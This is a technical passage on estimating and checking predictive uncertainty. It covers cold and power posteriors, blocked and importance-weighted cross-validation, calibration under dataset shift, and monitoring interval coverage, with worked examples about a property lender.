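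For neural networks, Wenzel and colleagues reported the opposite in 2020, with better predictions from a posterior narrower than the standard one. They made this "cold posterior" by raising the whole posterior, prior included, to the power 1/T with T below 1. Unlike the T in temperature scaling, this T changes the spread of the weights and not the logits directly. In a Laplace approximation, the covariance of the weights is multiplied by T, so T = 0.01 makes the standard deviation of every logit ten times smaller but doesn't change which inputs have the most uncertain logits.

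*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) investigates what causes the effect. The experiments covered three image collections, four families of prior and seven approximate methods, with T varied from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The family of prior made almost no difference. The effect was strong for methods that give each weight an independent Gaussian, varied for the Laplace approximation, and was weak for groups of networks that training pushes apart, which also gave some of the best predictions. This suggests that a cold posterior partly makes up for a crude approximation, much as validation tuning did for the cruder versions of Laplace-LoRA.

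Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning T on validation data before experimenting with priors. However, they kept each prior's hyperparameters fixed, so a well-chosen prior precision might have removed some of the effect. They also selected training settings by accuracy rather than NLL, which may have favoured settings with poor uncertainty estimates. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the same pattern in agents that learn to play games, which perform better at lower temperatures.

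For simpler models, the power η hardly matters once there is a reasonable amount of data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that predictions from all powers within a fixed range become nearly identical as the sample grows. For example, in a model with a single unknown mean, a flat prior and noise of variance 1, the standard deviation for the next observation after n observations is √(1 + 1/(ηn)). Halving η from 1 to 1/2 widens the error bar by 8% with 5 observations, but by only 0.5% with 100, because almost all the uncertainty is then noise.

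Choosing the power η by cross-validation is unreliable in the small samples where the choice matters. In simulations by McLatchie and colleagues, leave-one-out usually chose a power of zero, which ignores the data, or an infinite one, which ignores uncertainty about the parameters. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) also reports that choosing the power from data is difficult. It instead uses a formula to correct the posterior variance, and this gave correct coverage for grouped data.

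Tempering also fails to fix the most common fault, a wrong noise level. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the model assumes 1, nominal 95% intervals cover about 67% of new observations in a large sample, whatever the tempering power. A conformal factor of about 3.9 instead of 1.96 would restore 95% coverage. Neural networks are different because they often have more weights than training cases, so the posterior doesn't narrow as the theorem requires. Tuning T is therefore worthwhile for an approximate Bayesian network, but for a regression with a few coefficients and a hundred observations, the held-out cases are better used to set the width of the intervals.

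## Inputs that differ from the training data

A predictor's uncertainty matters most as a warning when an input is unlike anything in the training data, but neither the marginal likelihood nor cross-validation tests predictions on such inputs. Leave-one-out cross-validation keeps each record's nearest neighbours in the training data, so it mostly tests interpolation. Random folds have the same weakness, because almost every held-out record has a similar record in the training folds. The marginal likelihood includes predictions made from very little data, but these are still predictions of training records.

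### Records that come in groups

Suppose a lender has 200 past sales, ten in each of 20 apartment buildings. The buildings' average prices have a standard deviation of $20,000, and the flats within a building vary around that average by $10,000. In units of $10,000, the between-building variance is 4 and the within-building variance is 1. A flexible model can recognise a building, for example from its coordinates, and predict a held-out flat from the nine others. The error variance is then

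1 + 1/(1/4 + 9/1) ≈ 1.11

The first term is the flat's own variation, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the building's average after nine sales. If the lender leaves out the whole building, the model has only the other 19 buildings to learn from, and the error variance is

4 + 1 + 4.1/19 ≈ 5.22

The last term is the uncertainty about the overall average price. The standard error of prediction is $10,500 for a flat in a building that is in the training data and $22,800 for a flat in a new building. Random five-fold cross-validation gives about $10,600, because a held-out flat usually still has seven or eight neighbours in the training folds. If the lender sets the width of its nominal 95% intervals from the leave-one-out errors, they cover only 63% of sales in a new building.

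The choice of test can also change which model is chosen. Suppose a second model ignores the neighbours and uses general features, such as age and floor area, that explain half of the between-building variance.

| Model uses | Typical error, one flat left out | Typical error, whole building left out |
|---|---|---|
| Other sales in the same building | $10,500 | $22,800 |
| General features | $17,300 | $17,300 |

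Leave-one-out selects the first model and leave-one-building-out selects the second. Leave-one-out is the right choice if the lender will only value more flats in the same 20 buildings.

If the model has a term for the building, the marginal likelihood can handle groups without holding out any data. It then estimates the variances between and within buildings from all 200 sales and gives a new building the wider error bar. Without that term, it treats the 200 sales as independent evidence. The data contain only 20 buildings, so any estimate of the between-building standard deviation has a standard error of about 16%.

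To check error bars, *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* compares each held-out error with the variance from the fit that left out the same data, because the variance from the full data belongs to a predictor that has more information. In the example, the full-data error bar for a flat in a known building is about $10,500. It would look far too small beside the leave-one-building-out errors, even if the model gave flats in new buildings the correct error bar of $22,800.

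### Leaving out whole blocks

Ecologists often meet this problem because neighbouring plots resemble each other, as do animals in one herd and closely related species. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommended block cross-validation, which leaves out a whole region, period, animal or branch of the family tree at a time. A related method leaves out one record and everything inside a buffer around it.

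One study simulated the abundance of a species on 100 landscapes of 50 × 50 cells and measured the true error of a model fitted to one landscape by predicting the others. Random folds gave error estimates that were much too low, while blocks and buffers came much closer. The model's errors were correlated over about ten cells. A buffer of that radius was enough, but blocks had to be substantially larger, because records at the edge of a block still have neighbours outside it.

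The same thing happened with tracking data from 43 female elk. With random folds, predictions of where the animals would go looked outstanding. When Roberts and colleagues left out whole animals instead, performance dropped and varied much more from fold to fold.

In a third test, Roberts and colleagues chose between eight polynomial models of body mass for 50 simulated species. Random folds and ordinary leave-one-out found the correct model in only 12% to 18% of simulations, usually because they chose one that was too complex. The Akaike information criterion, which is based on the likelihood, did best, at 60%, when applied to a regression that modelled the relatedness between species. Blocked cross-validation also did well. A likelihood that describes the dependence correctly can therefore beat cross-validation at choosing a model. The likelihood-based approach still gave error estimates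 that were too optimistic, however. The study measured prediction error instead of interval coverage, but an error estimate that is too low leads to error bars that are too narrow.

Blocking can also make the estimated error too high. If the lender leaves out a region that contains all the large houses, the model has to extrapolate during testing, even if it will only value ordinary houses once deployed. Roberts and colleagues therefore advise making blocks no larger than the dependence requires and using each block as its own fold, which keeps as much data as possible for training. When the deployed model will have to extrapolate, they recommend holding out a range of inputs. A lender who expects to see larger houses than before could hold out the largest tenth and check whether the error bars widen enough.

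### Weighting cases by where the system will work

Sometimes the inputs in use are of familiar kinds but in new proportions. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, corrected for it by weighting each held-out loss:

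score = (1/n) Σⱼ [p_use(xⱼ) / p_train(xⱼ)] × loss for record j, predicted without it

Here p_train and p_use are the probability densities of the inputs in training and in use. Averaging over training inputs weights each loss by p_train, which cancels the denominator and leaves the average loss over the inputs in use. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error in use for a model trained on n − 1 records. This holds for any model and any loss, including the NLL.

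Suppose city-centre homes make up 10% of past sales but will make up half of future valuations. Each centre sale gets a weight of 5 and each other sale a weight of 0.56. If the average held-out NLL is 2 in the centre and 1 elsewhere, ordinary cross-validation gives 1.1 and the weighted version gives 1.5, the correct figure for the new mix.

Sugiyama and colleagues first fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training data towards the test region. The average squared error on test data was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, close to the best achievable 0.069. On 14 sets of brain recordings, where the signals drifted between sessions, weighted cross-validation gave fewer classification errors than ordinary cross-validation on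 three and tied on the rest.

The proof assumes that the ratio of densities is finite and known. In the toy problems, estimating the densities from data made the results only slightly worse, but those problems had one or two input variables. Estimating two densities and dividing them works poorly with many input variables, so later methods estimate the ratio directly.

Weighting also makes the score noisier. In the straight-line experiment, the largest possible weight is about 29, and the 150 training records give roughly as precise a score as ten records from the test distribution would. If the system will receive inputs from regions where the training data have no density, there are no records there to reweight.

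Covariate shift causes much less trouble when the model is right. Sugiyama and colleagues note that unweighted fitting still finds the correct parameters in that case, given enough data. The same reasoning applies to the marginal likelihood, because one setting is then best for every input. When the model is wrong, no single setting is best for every input, and both the marginal likelihood and unweighted cross-validation favor the one that best suits the training inputs.

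Recent work tries to avoid estimating the densities. *Weighted Leave-One-Out Cross Validation* (2025) describes a correction for Gaussian processes. The correction's weights depend on where the training inputs lie, so it adjusts to covariate shift automatically. It treats the unknown function as a draw from the Gaussian process, so it presumably works less well if the kernel is badly wrong.

*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) deals with a different change, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Its method chooses hyperparameters separately for each batch of unlabelled cases by predicting which setting will be most accurate on that batch. Suppose classifier A is right on 95% of faulty parts and 80% of sound ones, while B is right on 60% and 99%. If half the parts are faulty, A is more accurate, at 87.5% against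 79.5%. If only a tenth are faulty, B is more accurate, at 95.1% against 81.5%. Ordinary validation on equal numbers of faulty and sound parts would select A for both batches.

An engineer often has no sample of the new inputs before release. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) therefore tunes every method on the original data only and tests it at increasing degrees of shift. It warns that methods tuned this way can be overconfident on the shifted data. It also cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who studied classifiers that have to work in new domains and found that, when every method was tuned by the same procedure, carefully tuned standard training matched most of the specialised algorithms. A reported gain from a new uncertainty method may therefore come partly from how its developers tuned it.

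### Calibration on clean data and on corrupted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the classic test of whether calibration survives a shift. The researchers tuned image classifiers by the log score on clean held-out images and also fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on clean images. They then tested the classifiers on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. In a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones. The table gives the ECE over all the shifted versions.

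| Task | Quartile | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet photographs | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet photographs | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
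| Advertisement clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on distorted photographs, but its calibration error was several times larger under the harsher distortions than under mild ones. On the advertisement data, it did worse than no correction. A single temperature, fitted on data where the network is mostly right, cannot adjust for a drop in accuracy on other data. Averaging ten separately trained networks did better on photographs because the networks disagree more on unfamiliar images, which lowers the average confidence.

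Ovadia and colleagues tuned nearly everything on clean validation data, so their results show the limits of validation search but don't show that the marginal likelihood would do better. The closest test is a variational network (one that learns a distribution over its weights), whose prior widths they set by empirical Bayes on CIFAR-10. Its median expected calibration error was 0.064, lower than the plain network's but higher than with temperature scaling. The variational network also had a different architecture, which may explain some of the difference.

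In another of their experiments, classifiers trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA were tested on a mixture that included 60 classes they had not been trained on. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Researchers have studied this problem more since then, but *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still calls it largely under-studied. In astronomy, *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) estimates the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate their distances. On data similar to the training data, the model's 90% intervals contained the true redshift for 89.0% to 90.6% of the galaxies in each tenth of the sample, sorted by brightness. On shifted samples, it fell further behind TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained model for tabular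 data, as the shift grew. The training data also fix the range of redshifts that the model considers, so even its widest interval excludes a galaxy beyond that range.

### Overconfidence far from the data

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The output of such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. Far enough along any straight line away from the data, the logit therefore grows in proportion to distance, and the confidence approaches 100%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in two-class networks. If the logit has mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

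logistic(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off, and the averaged confidence does too. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4 at some input, the plain network is 88% confident and the averaged prediction is 68% confident. At an input 100 times as far out, the plain network is practically certain, while the averaged confidence is 69%. If the standard deviation at the first input were 1, the averaged confidence would level off at 96%. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough to prove that the confidence levels off, but the level depends on the Gaussian's covariance, which depends on the prior variance.

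Validation data contain little information about the prior variance. As in the earlier example with three weights, the prior hardly affects outputs that depend on well-determined weights. Validation inputs resemble the training inputs, so their outputs depend mostly on such weights, and the held-out NLL barely changes with the prior variance. The marginal likelihood does give an estimate, but this estimate depends mainly on the size of the well-determined weights and on the assumption that the other weights have the same prior.

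Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added unfamiliar inputs to the tuning. They chose the prior variance that minimised

NLL on validation cases − λ × average entropy on unfamiliar inputs

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, so the second term rewards uncertainty on the unfamiliar inputs, which were images of random noise. In the experiments, λ was 0.25. A larger value would increase uncertainty on all inputs, including ordinary ones. No data can determine the right value, so an operator has to decide how many needless reviews to accept for each failure caught.

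A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 62.5% on pictures of house numbers. Temperature scaling lowered this to 54.6%, and a Laplace approximation on the last layer lowered it to 45.9%. The AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images hardly changed. It was 0.958 for the original network, 0.961 with temperature scaling and 0.964 with the Laplace approximation, so an operator who flags a fixed share of inputs would gain almost nothing from either method.

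On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000, confidence was 98.7% for the plain network, 98.4% after temperature scaling and 17.4% with the Laplace approximation. The AUROC rose from 0.11 to 1.00. That test favours the method, because the tuning also used noise images. Even so, the last-layer version failed the same test on a network trained on handwritten digits, with a confidence of 99.9%. An approximation that covered all the layers lowered it to 55.6%.

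Unfamiliar inputs are easy to collect for this kind of tuning because they need no labels. But the result holds only for inputs like those in the tuning set, so an engineer who tunes on random noise learns little about how the predictor will behave on, for example, images from a new camera. Photographs from a site that the system will not serve would be a more realistic choice.

### Data that keep changing

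Immer and colleagues suggest that the marginal likelihood is useful in nonstationary settings, where the data change over time and validation data may not be available. This seems reasonable, because after a change an operator may have only a few dozen labelled cases from the new period, and holding out a fifth of them leaves too few for either fitting or validation. A validation set from before the change reflects the old conditions. The marginal likelihood needs no held-out data, so it can use every new case.

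Immer and colleagues did not test inputs that differ from the training data. Their experiments used fixed regression and image data sets, and they list continual learning, in which a model keeps training as new tasks arrive, as future work. Lotfi and colleagues criticise the marginal likelihood as a guide to prediction, but they frame the goal as predicting withheld data from the same distribution, so their experiments don't settle the question either. The results for fine-tuned language models are a reason for caution, because the marginal likelihood did worst with the fewest examples, when a method that needs no held-out set should help most.

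Removing the validation set also gives a model no information about the future. Suppose a model assumes that an index has a constant mean, but the data are 100 readings with mean 0 followed by 100 with mean 1, all with noise of variance 1. The marginal likelihood gives a mean of about 0.5 and a variance of about 1.25. Random cross-validation gives similar estimates, and the 95% intervals cover 95% of the old readings. If the next 100 readings have a mean of 2, the intervals cover only 76% of them.

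Reassigning the dates at random would leave this model's marginal likelihood unchanged, so it cannot contain any evidence of drift. A test that keeps the readings in time order gives clear evidence. If the analyst fits the model to the first 100 readings and predicts the second 100, the intervals cover only 83%. The conditional marginal likelihood, which scores later data given earlier data, would also show the drop if the analyst kept the data in time order.

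The marginal likelihood is much more useful when the model allows the mean to change. If the mean takes a random step between periods, the typical step size is a hyperparameter, and the log marginal likelihood is the total log score of forecasting each period from the ones before it. With dozens of periods, the model can estimate how fast conditions usually change and widen its forecasts accordingly. It would still not account for a sudden change larger than any in the record. For data that drift steadily, using the marginal likelihood to set uncertainty is therefore reasonable if the model includes the drift, and an engineer can check this by predicting the most recent periods from the earlier ones.

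### What monitoring can detect after release

Some checks need no outcomes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which concerns classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, recommends two-sample tests, which estimate whether the features of recent inputs and training inputs could come from the same distribution. A lender who makes 1,000 valuations a month can run such a test every month. The test detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss a rise in interest rates that lowers every price by 10% but leaves the homes' features unchanged.

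Measuring coverage requires outcomes, which arrive later and in smaller numbers. If 50 of the 1,000 homes sell each month, the lender can compare 50 intervals a month with actual prices. The table shows how many outcomes give an 80% chance of detecting undercoverage of nominal 95% intervals, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the intervals are right.

| True coverage | Outcomes needed | Time at 50 a month |
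|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 | About two weeks |
| 90% | About 170 | Three and a half months |
| 93% | About 870 | Almost a year and a half |

The delay between a valuation and its sale adds to these detection times. The lender can detect a problem sooner by using the size of each error instead of only counting misses. If errors are Gaussian, a test based on the average squared standardised error needs about 100 outcomes instead of 170 to detect 90% coverage, but a few extreme errors can also trigger it. Repeated checks raise the number of false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

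Reporting a range is often more useful than reporting a pass or fail. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion, for setting cautious thresholds. These bounds also suit monitoring. If 88 of the first 100 intervals contain the sale price, the 95% limits for the true coverage are 80% and 94%, so the lender can conclude that the intervals are too narrow, but not by how much.

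The outcomes also have to represent the cases of interest. Homes that sell quickly may be easier to value than homes that don't. A lender can correct for this by ordering full appraisals for a small random sample of the valuations it accepts.

Overall coverage can look fine for years while the intervals for unfamiliar cases miss too often. Suppose one sale in 50 is in a new building, where the intervals from the first example cover 63%. Overall coverage is then 94.4%, and detecting the shortfall would take more than 7,000 outcomes, or over twelve years. If the lender tracks new buildings separately, seven sales are enough, though at one such sale a month that still takes seven months. Two or more misses among seven would happen only 4% of the time with correct intervals, but about 80% of the time with intervals that cover 63%.
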